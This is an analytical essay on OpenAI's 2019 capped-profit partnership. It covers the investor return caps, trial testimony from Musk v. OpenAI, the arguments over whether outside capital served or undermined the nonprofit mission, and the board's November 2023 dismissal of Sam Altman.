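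At the 2026 trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target amount, Luciano-Adams reported. That total included a target for the nonprofit. The agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and allotted the nonprofit $6.08 billion. This was 100 times the value of its contribution, the same multiple the first-round investors had, but on a small base.

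The table below, calculated from Schizer's figures, shows how OpenAI would have divided its profits if the $275 billion stayed fixed and nobody else invested.

| Total profits paid out | To other investors | To OpenAI Nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $269 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
| $538 billion | $269 billion | $269 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $269 billion | $731 billion | 73% |
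| $10 trillion | $269 billion | $9.7 trillion | 97% |

OpenAI would have had to pay out about $538 billion before the nonprofit received half. The yearly increases in investors' targets and each new investment with its own cap would have raised that figure.

Schizer thought the nonprofit had done badly. Its $6 billion target was 2.2% of the total, while Microsoft's was about 15 times larger, and he questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was that much more important. His comparison leaves out the nonprofit's right to everything above the targets, which would have been worth far more than $6 billion in the outcome OpenAI was hoping for. But his criticism was fair for less spectacular outcomes. A company that pays out $200 billion over its lifetime is an enormous success by ordinary standards, yet at that level there would have been no excess for the nonprofit to receive.

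His figures also suggest that the argument about the first round's 100-times cap was incomplete without the amounts invested. The nonprofit had to wait for the sum of all the caps, and a low multiple on a large investment can add more to that sum than a high multiple on a small one. Microsoft's cap of $92 billion was a third of the total. At 100 times, the first-round investors would have had to put in $920 million to have a cap that large.

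Money that reached the nonprofit would not have benefited the public until it was spent, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the nonprofit would spend it. TechCrunch reported in March 2019 that the money would go to educational programmes and advocacy, which could hardly have used hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Incentives below the cap

Until an investor reaches the cap, it has the same interest in profit as a shareholder in an ordinary company. In the example, the $10 million stake is one three-hundredth of OpenAI, so if OpenAI pays out another $300 million, the investor receives another $1 million, with or without a cap. The cap matters only after the investor has received $1 billion. An investor who expects OpenAI to end up worth $50 billion therefore has as much reason as any shareholder to want it to release products sooner or spend less on safety research.

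The cap can matter earlier, when OpenAI has to choose between a safe plan and a gamble. Suppose the safe plan is certain to produce $100 billion in profits, while the gamble has a 5% chance of producing $6 trillion and otherwise produces nothing. An uncapped investor with a three-hundredth share would receive about $333 million from the safe plan and an average of $1 billion from the gamble. For an investor with the same share and a $1 billion cap, winning the gamble would pay $1 billion instead of $20 billion. The gamble would then be worth an average of only $50 million, so the capped investor would prefer the safe plan.

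The cap could help if racing to build AGI is a gamble of that kind, with a small chance of immense profits. It doesn't affect everyday commercial decisions that could never take an investor past the cap. It also doesn't make investors care about harm to other people, so neither investor would consider the danger to the public when deciding whether to take the gamble.

Once an investor's stake had reached the cap, further growth would bring the investor no more money, but a setback could still cost it payments it had not yet received. The investor would therefore want OpenAI to pay out cash instead of spending it on research, and would have a strong reason to ask for a higher cap. The general partner could refuse both requests.

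OpenAI needed the priority clause as well as the cap because it would have to make safety decisions long before its investors reached their caps, while they still stood to gain from more revenue.

### Whether 100 times was too high

The first-round cap of 100 times the investment drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch noted that the cap would not affect a $10 million investor until the investment had returned $1 billion, and that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals while still allowing huge returns. Zingales later called 100 times "almost infinite return".

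In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, Irpan (2020) compared the cap with what investors make by backing a really good startup early, a return that only the most extraordinary startups exceed. He also raised the worry that OpenAI might later raise the cap from 100 times the investment to 1,000 times.

Irpan thought the two sides disagreed less about the size of the cap than about AGI. Supporters of the partnership mostly gave AGI at least a 5% chance of arriving in the near term. If it did, OpenAI could make far more than 100 times its investors' money, and under the cap most of it would go to the nonprofit. Critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it, and suspected that the talk of AGI was a front for staying solvent. If they were right, OpenAI was an ordinary startup, and its investors had given up nothing by agreeing to a limit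 they would never reach.

OpenAI defended the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". If an investor either receives the full capped amount or loses everything, an investment capped at 100 times breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1 in 100. With a cap of 20 times, the chance has to be 1 in 20, and with a cap of six times, 1 in 6. Someone who gave OpenAI a 3% chance could reasonably accept the first round's cap of 100 times and turn down a cap of 20 times. In March 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product and no plan to develop one soon, 3% would not have been an absurd estimate.

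Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument at the trial. When Musk's lawyer said that a $92 billion return was "not bad", Nadella told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'", according to Luciano-Adams. Nadella added that Microsoft had spent significant sums supporting OpenAI's work beyond the $13 billion.

The limit turned out to matter, though critics had said it never would. In the stylised example, the first investors reach their cap within seven years. Microsoft (2025) also valued its stake at about $135 billion after the 2025 recapitalization, well above the $92 billion target set less than three years earlier. Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review that when she and others first heard about the cap, they thought the nonprofit would never get any money. By 2025 she was arguing that investors would not care so much about the cap unless they expected to make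 more than it allowed.

OpenAI was right that the first investors took a serious risk, but that does not show that they needed a cap as high as 100 times their investment. Only four months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion with a cap of 20 times, one of the two multiples TechCrunch had suggested. However, Microsoft also gained commercial rights, while a venture capital firm would have received only its share of the profits and might have demanded a higher cap. OpenAI's later success is poor evidence either way, because a successful investment may have been unlikely to succeed when it was made.

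OpenAI's prediction that it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed has not come true so far. Its $852 billion valuation is about three times the $275 billion its investors were due under the 2023 terms, while 100 times the amount due would be $27.5 trillion. The prediction assumed that OpenAI would succeed in its mission, so the company could still create that much value, even though the caps are gone.

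The critics had a stronger case for a lower multiple, especially because of its effect on investors' incentives. Assuming the first investors bought in at a $3 billion valuation and were not diluted, a cap of 20 times their investment would have stopped their gains once OpenAI was worth $60 billion. With a cap of 100 times, they would have kept gaining until it was worth $300 billion, its valuation in April 2025.

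## The view that investor money served the mission

OpenAI needed the caps and the priority clause only because it had accepted money from investors. Its leaders and lawyers defend that decision, arguing that the mission cost more than donors would ever give, and that the nonprofit kept its authority and became far richer.

### The case for taking the money

OpenAI gives its fullest defence in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2025. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets as it prepared to restructure. OpenAI replied that its founders had expected donations to pay for the work, until research showed how much progress depended on computing power. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing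 to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

The argument starts from OpenAI's Charter, which states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society. Staying there would take billions of dollars, but donors gave about $133 million in five years. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that if it had refused investors, richer companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI" would have overtaken it. On this view, OpenAI would have kept its legal form as a charity but lost any influence over AGI.

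OpenAI made a shorter version of this case when it announced the partnership in 2019, writing that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising capital and serving the mission. Altman repeated it to Musk in an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that they "saw no alternative", given the capital they needed and that they wanted to preserve a way to give AGI to humanity. He added that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it, a power that does not appear in the purple box.

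After the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that donations alone cannot pay for some nonprofit missions, and that AI was a "textbook example". His colleague Sarah Eddy said that the for-profit structures Musk described as stealing a charity were what made the mission feasible.

OpenAI's claim in the letter that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop is doubtful. By 2020 its known funding was the donations, Microsoft's $1 billion and whatever the first investors had put in, so it probably did not have billions to spend on one model. But the argument does not depend on that figure, because even Microsoft's $1 billion was far more than donors gave.

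### Whether OpenAI had to lead

The cost of frontier systems supports this view only if OpenAI had to build them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified for Musk that OpenAI needed massive computing power for commercial products, but that this power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra.

Brockman had described parts of a cheaper role for OpenAI in his January 2018 email to Musk. He wanted OpenAI to give governments unbiased policy advice, since they often distrusted what companies told them. He also wanted it to do work that benefited other researchers, and to keep other laboratories honest by example. A modest research institute could do all of that. But in the same email he planned for custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 employees by the end of 2020, so he did not see these tasks as a substitute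 for building the most advanced systems.

Someone who shares his view can reply that a laboratory behind the frontier studies weaker systems than the ones it hopes to make safe, and that the companies building the stronger ones have little reason to listen to it. That is plausible, but a laboratory at the frontier also adds to the race towards AGI. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who is now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he told Musk in front of the staff in February 2018 that such racing was unsafe. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk had just said he would pursue AGI at Tesla, and he called Achiam a "jackass". In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would "scale much faster than we'd planned".

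Achiam defended OpenAI at the trial. A good argument on OpenAI's behalf is that Google was already spending heavily, so the race would have gone on without OpenAI. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI made the race faster or safer by joining it. The founders had to judge that in advance, and the need for billions of dollars followed from their judgement.

### Larger gifts, public money and loans

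Suppose OpenAI did have to compete at the frontier. It might still have found money that gave nobody a claim on its profits.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised this point with Altman at the trial, saying that Stanford University had recently raised over $3 billion in a year and that other nonprofits also raised billions. Altman did not dispute it. The comparison is generous to Musk's side, because Stanford can ask generations of alumni for donations, while OpenAI was two years old in early 2018 and had about 50 or 60 employees. OpenAI would have needed more than 100 times its average annual donations to match Stanford.

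OpenAI did seek donations. According to Courthouse News, Altman testified that he raised millions of dollars early on from Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2017 Brockman wrote that Musk was about to ask someone else to donate. The emails OpenAI has published do not show a later campaign for donations in the billions, although Brockman reported in January 2018 that potential backers had some appetite for donating.

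The low total is also weaker evidence about donors in general than it looks, because OpenAI had relied heavily on one of them. Musk gave $5 million a quarter until he stopped in May 2017, according to KTVU. That is $20 million a year, compared with OpenAI's average of about $27 million a year from all donors. He later refused to resume funding because of a dispute over control and whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, so his refusal did not show that other wealthy people would refuse to pay for AI research.

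In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". That figure may have included money promised by the partnership's first investors, but OpenAI was not about to close. When its lawyers wrote in 2025 that it had needed capital to "survive", they were describing a danger of falling behind. Musk already thought that danger was acute by the end of 2018.

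Public money was another possibility, and Brockman's 2017 plan ended with a government project. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that Altman, seeking funding for OpenAI, told US officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch". If the report is accurate, OpenAI did try for public money, but its failure is weak evidence of how officials would have treated a better-founded request. In 2025 OpenAI proposed more federal support for AI infrastructure, while Altman said that it did not want guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*.

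Loans were the least realistic option. A lender has no claim on profits beyond its interest, which would have suited a charity, but OpenAI had no product and so no income to repay a loan. At 8%, the interest on $1 billion would have been $80 million a year, about three times OpenAI's average annual donations. None of the options in the published emails involves borrowing.

Large backers of any kind may have been rare. Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing", according to California Insider. He had an interest in saying so, and Khosla Ventures had invested earlier, though nobody is known to have offered OpenAI $1 billion as a gift. OpenAI argues convincingly that donations on the scale it was receiving could not pay for a frontier laboratory, but it has not shown that it tested how much more donors would have given.

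### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI also argues that the nonprofit lost little by the deal. It kept control of the business and the right to everything above the caps. According to the letter, it received a capped stake equal to the fair market value of the assets it handed over in 2019. The letter cites an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board requested.

At the trial, OpenAI called two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, to rebut Musk's expert witness, Schizer, Local News Matters reported. Hemel found that 92% of the 100 largest charities in the United States had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was also not exceptional for a subsidiary to be bigger than its parent, and gave the example of the trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. In most of the cases he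 examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's did.

Musk's lawyers had compared a charity's business to a museum gift shop, saying the shop should not outgrow the museum. According to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom, Hemel answered that gift shops are usually part of the nonprofit museum. He added that OpenAI's nonprofit pursues its mission through its business, much as the Mozilla Foundation does through the company that makes the Firefox browser.

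His survey shows that charities commonly own businesses, but not how many have moved nearly all their staff and technology into one and then sold outsiders a share of the profits. The Mozilla Foundation's company earns money through deals with firms such as Google, but the foundation owns all of it, so there are no outside shareholders to satisfy. Hershey has outside shareholders, but selling more chocolate rarely conflicts with running a school. OpenAI wrote its priority clause because it expected its mission and sales might conflict.

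Coates testified that the nonprofit had turned a contribution worth $60 million into a stake now worth $200 billion. That is growth of more than 3,000 times. Schizer had testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in 2023 and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. Coates replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. He agreed that the nonprofit would own a larger share of the business if it had never taken outside investment, but said the business would be a "much smaller pie".

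Coates is almost certainly right on that comparison, because without investors the nonprofit would be as rich today only if it had built a $200 billion business on donations. But OpenAI could have taken the same investments on terms that left the nonprofit with more, which was closer to Schizer's complaint. At a valuation of $852 billion, each additional percentage point of ownership would be worth about $8.5 billion. Coates's point about the smaller pie does not address this possibility, and Schizer did not show that investors would have accepted less. The jury did not have to choose between them because it found that Musk had sued too late. Each side also attacked the other's expert as a paid witness. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, and Musk's lawyers questioned Coates about his pay.

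### Whether a richer charity advances the mission

When Molo asked Brockman whether he might have breached his duty to humanity, Brockman said he did not believe so. "I believe we've created the most well-resourced non-profit in history," he added. When Molo suggested to Altman that donations would have left the nonprofit with more, Altman said he did not believe anything he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit.

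These are strong answers to the charge that OpenAI's leaders emptied the charity, but they do not settle whether OpenAI has advanced its mission. Money can help advance it. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, funds work on Alzheimer's disease and on protecting people as AI advances. But if OpenAI released a dangerous system to keep up with its rivals, grants for medical research would not undo the harm.

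The wealth also gives the nonprofit a reason to favour growth. Most of it is a stake in the business, so the Foundation gains when OpenAI sells more and may lose when the board delays a product. Under the 2019 terms, most of its potential gain lay above the caps, whereas an ordinary shareholding gains value whenever the company's valuation rises. The directors still have a legal duty to put the mission first, but doing so could now cost the charity much more money.

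OpenAI's better reply is Hemel's point that the business itself carries out the mission. OpenAI's letter gives the example of ChatGPT, which has a free version and had more than 500 million users by May 2025. On this view the test is how the business behaves, and the witnesses disagreed about that. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety and that he had not seen OpenAI put profit first. Campbell testified that by the end of 2024 OpenAI was disbanding her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. Kolter helps govern the company, and Campbell appeared for its opponent. Neither the number of safety staff nor the disbanding of teams shows whether OpenAI has given up revenue for safety when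 it had to choose.

### How far the argument reaches

In 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware. Courthouse News reported that investment in OpenAI's business had reached about $175 billion by May 2026, including the value of the technology the nonprofit contributed. In 2024 Altman said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and was building AGI, according to Fortune.

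OpenAI's need for capital has no fixed limit because it depends on what rivals spend. OpenAI told Bonta that the pressures of 2019 "have only intensified". It cited planned AI spending in 2025 of up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google, and the more than $12 billion that Musk had raised for his AI company, xAI. Seven of OpenAI's former leaders had also founded a competitor, Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and that those who invested had made their money conditional on changing it. The need for capital was OpenAI's reason both for creating the capped partnership in 2019 and for replacing it six years later.

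If investors had demanded a veto over any safety delay longer than a month, the necessity argument would have favoured accepting, provided that falling behind would defeat the mission and no other money was available. There may be an exception when a rival shares OpenAI's aims, because the Charter promises to assist such a rival and OpenAI would not need to outspend a project it was helping. But OpenAI's letter described its competitors as for-profit companies without a charitable mission, which suggests the exception would rarely apply.

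OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's control limits what it can concede to investors. Under the plan it described to Bonta, the nonprofit alone would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the business. An investor veto over safety would be hard to reconcile with these powers. But this limit does not follow from the need for capital. OpenAI announced its restructuring in December 2024, and the board decided in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

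## The view that the mission gave way in 2019

Critics of the partnership argue that in March 2019 OpenAI made itself dependent on investors, because it would keep needing more capital, and that from then on its mission came first only on paper.

### The reaction in 2019

The announcement started an argument immediately. Irpan wrote his assessment the next day but shared it with few people, because "lots of people were yelling" and he wanted to stay out of the dispute. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) complained that OpenAI had apparently switched sectors "willy-nilly", and asked what that meant for its stated intentions. Futurism's *The AI Nonprofit Elon Musk Founded and Quit Is Now For-Profit* said the wish to make more money made the group's future less clear.

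TechCrunch compared the partnership with the founders' 2015 aim of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wrote that this need would now inform OpenAI's decisions, and asked how OpenAI still differed from the giant companies it had set itself against. But it accepted that a nonprofit can hardly outspend such companies, and suggested, half seriously, that a profitable business is also free from financial obligations.

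On the ordinary meaning of the words, the critics were right that the 2015 phrase no longer described OpenAI. The founders had written about a need, and an organisation that plans to spend billions it does not have needs to give investors a reason to invest. OpenAI could have pointed out that the purple box denied any obligation for the partnership to make a profit, but this was a technical defence, since a need is different from an obligation. Altman had been even firmer in a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Around 2019 he spoke of using "some of the benefits of capitalism".

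Benjamin Recht, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, went further after Microsoft invested that July. He said that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves, as Kahn reported in Fortune's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). He called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". If Recht was right, the mission did not give way in 2019, because the founders had never put it first. Some evidence against him is that OpenAI's early work included free software that other researchers used to train and test their own systems.

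Musk's later accusation assumes that OpenAI was a real charity and that its leaders took it. "It is not okay to steal a charity," he told jurors in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). He had supported a for-profit arm himself but, KTVU reported, he accused Altman and Brockman of letting it overshadow the nonprofit to enrich themselves. When he first sued, in 2024, OpenAI responded with his own emails about its need for billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The emails weaken Musk's credibility but don't refute the accusation, which people without a rival company had already made in 2019.

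### Employees with a share of the profits

One version of the critics' case does not depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI moved its researchers and nearly all its technology into the partnership. The nonprofit's board kept the right to give orders, but it had no other staff who could build AI if the partnership's employees refused. OpenAI then gave those employees a share of future profits.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, explains why this combination matters. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies shed their social commitments. For example, a company might spend money to keep its pollution low, and a bidder might offer its shareholders a high price because he plans to stop that spending. A shareholder with one vote in a million knows that her decision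 will not settle the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for the pollution and accepts. Directors who want to keep control can foresee such a bid, so they adopt the dirtier strategy first. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can prevent the drift by taking power away from shareholders, for example by giving it to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation.

OpenAI followed this advice closely by giving its investors no power to vote the board out. According to the note, this guarded against the wrong people, because the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", people or companies that OpenAI could not do without and that also held large stakes in its profits. Employees who leave together can stop a laboratory's work, while an ordinary shareholder can only complain or sell.

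Equity also changes what employees want. Someone on a fixed salary usually prefers a stable employer to one that takes big risks, since she may lose her job if a risk goes badly and her salary won't rise if it goes well. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and also holds units worth $2 million, well below their cap. A product launch that doubles the company's value would bring her a gain worth five years' pay. If the launch fails and the company shrinks, she can find another job quickly because AI companies compete for people like her.

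In February 2024, OpenAI employees sold equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The note describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.

This theory predicts what equity would tempt employees to want, which is weaker than evidence of what they wanted. According to Chan Loui, former employees told a court that OpenAI had committed itself to its charitable purpose to attract and keep the best researchers. Many of those researchers presumably cared about that purpose. But a person can join for the mission and still resist a decision that wipes out most of her wealth, and the 2019 terms required employees to accept such a decision.

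The note is less convincing about investors. It treats the threat from traditional shareholders as virtually nonexistent, yet a venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, was among the first to invest in the partnership. Even investors without a vote can exert pressure by refusing to fund the next round.

OpenAI might have paid its staff in some other way, but cash alone could secure only a few top researchers. As a pure charity, it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, Kahn reported from its tax disclosures. About 14 salaries of that size would have used up a year's average donations. The note considers share awards that grow if the company meets safety goals, typically over three years. However, somebody would have to measure safety, and that person would then control everyone's pay. A researcher's work might also do harm long after the award had paid out.

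It also suggests special debt. A company could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take out cheap loans that turn into equity if the founders abandon the mission. OpenAI could have used such money to pay employees in cash. But few lenders would accept those terms, and OpenAI had turned to investors because too little money was available on generous terms.

### One company as funder and supplier

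Microsoft's position in July 2019 was stronger than any employee's. It was the largest known investor, would supply OpenAI's computing, and was to be OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Kahn noted that part of Microsoft's $1 billion would probably come back to it as payment for cloud services. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit business and had a right, not yet used, to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

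That right is awkward for OpenAI's defenders because the nonprofit's board was supposed to restrain the investors. The board's voting rule might have allowed a Microsoft executive with no personal stake to vote, even though Microsoft had the most to gain.

Microsoft could influence OpenAI without a board seat because it supplied the company's servers, even though a limited partner has no power to manage the business. According to the Harvard note, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to those servers. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on AI and corporate law, places the change in 2019, when the board kept formal control while "parallel power centers" began to form around it.

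Microsoft would have hurt itself by cutting OpenAI off, since it stood to earn money from OpenAI's models. This limits the threat, but the critics' worry remains, because Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI running largely to have more technology to sell.

### Why stricter terms might not have helped

The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubted that OpenAI had the right idea and only needed better drafting. In a December 2023 article for the Harvard Business Review, which Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell, he suggested that the people who planned OpenAI's structure had no real incentive to write an airtight ban on pursuing profit, given the large investments involved. He also argued that even an airtight ban would have left two problems.

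A contract with a company doesn't stop its staff from leaving, and they hold most of its knowledge. An investor with no say in OpenAI could hire its chief executive and researchers and employ them without the charity's restrictions. Tallarita compared this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The other problem is competition for capital. If two laboratories are equally promising and only one has firmly ruled out putting profit first, investors will prefer the one that has left the matter vague. The stricter laboratory then has less money for computing and staff, and may fall behind.

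His point about incentives only partly fits the 2019 paperwork, because the purple box was fairly clear. His argument about capital has better support, since OpenAI's lawyers say its structure put off many potential investors. But Chan Loui cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted more than $20 billion under that structure, so the handicap was manageable for several years.

Fried and Reiter describe the general worry as the "standard critique" of boards like OpenAI's. A company can reward managers for raising profits, which it can measure. It has no comparable way to reward directors for benefiting humanity, so they have little incentive to resist pressure from investors, business partners, founders and staff with equity. Fried and Reiter agree that such directors may do too little, but add that directors who answer to nobody may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

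### From research to products

The critics' best evidence from OpenAI's own behaviour is how soon it started selling products. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it could create the most value by concentrating on new technologies, "not commercial products". Four months later it chose Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. In June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, an interface that let other companies build on its language models. It released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and introduced a $20-a-month subscription, ChatGPT Plus, in February 2023.

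OpenAI had not ruled out selling products. It had introduced the remark about commercial products with the word "today", and said its structure left it free to choose how to make a return. But it had also hoped to leave that choice until it had created safe AGI, and it gave up that hope within 15 months. In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman acknowledged how much OpenAI had changed, writing that when they started, "we did not contemplate products".

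ChatGPT is the most troubling item on the list for people worried about safety. According to the Harvard note, its release set off a race in Silicon Valley to develop and monetise AI. In 2019 OpenAI had been willing to merge with another organisation to avoid such a race.

These dates show that OpenAI's activities changed quickly, but not whether it ever put revenue ahead of safety, since one decision can serve both. In February 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access earns money and can also cut off customers who abuse the model. An outsider who sees only the sale cannot tell which reason mattered more. Cases in which safety and revenue clearly required different decisions would be better evidence for either side.

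### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers tried to use Brockman's journal to supply the missing evidence of motive. In one entry he asked, "What will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. TechCentral's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial* reports that the lawyers also used his November 2017 entries about Musk, including one where he called stealing the nonprofit from Musk "pretty morally bankrupt".

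Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking snippets that read very differently in context. Musk's lawyers did choose the entries that suited them, but the line about a billion dollars is hard to read innocently in any context.

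The trial also revealed financial ties between Brockman and Altman. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's personal wealth. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that the stake would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam", according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Brockman also testified that he had planned to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did.

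This record shows only that at least one founder, Brockman, was thinking about his own fortune well before the partnership existed, and that he later acquired one through it. OpenAI's voting rule was a weak protection against this conflict of interest, because it could keep him out of a vote on payouts while he still helped run the company every day.

The notes cannot show why OpenAI chose the partnership in 2019. Brockman wrote the November entries 16 months before the announcement, during a quarrel with Musk, and he was only one of the people who made the decision. His remark about stealing expresses a worry about wronging Musk, which is different from abandoning the mission.

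### Whether only the means changed

OpenAI's defenders reply that the partnership changed how OpenAI funded its mission but not the mission itself. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told TechCrunch that the new arrangement "isn't much of a shift internally". OpenAI wrote in its 2024 account of the dispute with Musk that he and the other founders had all recognised the need for a for-profit entity. On that account, the partnership put into practice a means of pursuing the mission that the founders had been discussing for two years.

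Brockman applied the same reasoning to selling technology. He told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it built, and that licensing would fund the work on AGI. If a licence was contrary to the mission, he said, "we won't do it". This is a reasonable policy, and charities often sell things to support their work, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a licence was contrary to the mission, and it needed the income. It had already limited its choices for one model by granting Microsoft an exclusive licence for a year.

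The law recognises the distinction between means and purpose to some extent. A charity that runs a hospital can close a ward and open a clinic without changing its purpose. Chan Loui considers a similar defence of OpenAI's later plan to remove the nonprofit from control. She finds it plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but thinks OpenAI Nonprofit had the more specific purpose of overseeing the development of AGI. Her objection therefore partly supports the 2019 partnership, under which the nonprofit kept control of the business and its purpose remained paramount.

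Critics can answer that in 2015 the founders presented the absence of shareholders as a protection in its own right, not just a method of funding. Latsonas compares OpenAI to a vegan who lectures his friends for years about how eating meat endangers humanity, then orders a steak and says he can do just as much good by making a few other changes. The vegan may have learned something new, or he may hold his old commitment less strictly.

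OpenAI had learned how much computing its research would require, but this did not weaken the founders' original reason for avoiding shareholders, which was that investors' interests could affect decisions. OpenAI showed that it still took this danger seriously when it wrote the priority clause. After 2019, someone had to resist investors whenever profit and the mission conflicted, which had not been necessary when OpenAI was a pure charity with no investors.

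The two views therefore disagree mainly about whether the new protections would hold, and that depends on three questions.

- **Could the board act on its power?** The defence of the partnership relies on the nonprofit's control. The argument about superstakeholders predicts that the board would back down once employees and Microsoft stood to lose money. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and employees threatened to leave in large numbers.
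- **Could anyone enforce the priority clause?** If the directors themselves stopped putting the mission first, investors would have no financial reason to object, and the public had no contract to rely on.
- **Would the terms outlast the next need for money?** OpenAI wrote them when it hoped to raise billions of dollars. Investors who could not vote could still refuse to pay for the next stage unless OpenAI changed the terms, and the more it needed to spend, the harder they would be to refuse.

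## Whether the board could use its power against investors and staff

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI Nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without consulting investors or staff. Pressure from both groups brought him back within five days. This was the hardest test so far of the board's authority under the 2019 structure.

### From the dismissal to the return

The board had shrunk from eight members in March 2019 to six. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever were executives. The others were D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after a series of departures.

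The independent directors asked Sutskever to put his concerns in writing. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

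On 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). They told him on a video call at noon. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. In a public statement, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

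Microsoft learned only moments beforehand that the board would fire Altman, Fried and Reiter write. It publicly said it remained committed to the partnership but privately pressed the board to reinstate him. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. By 18 November, Nadella had asked Microsoft's lawyers to draw up papers for a new company that could employ people leaving OpenAI, Luciano-Adams reported. Microsoft estimated that taking on Altman and his colleagues could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

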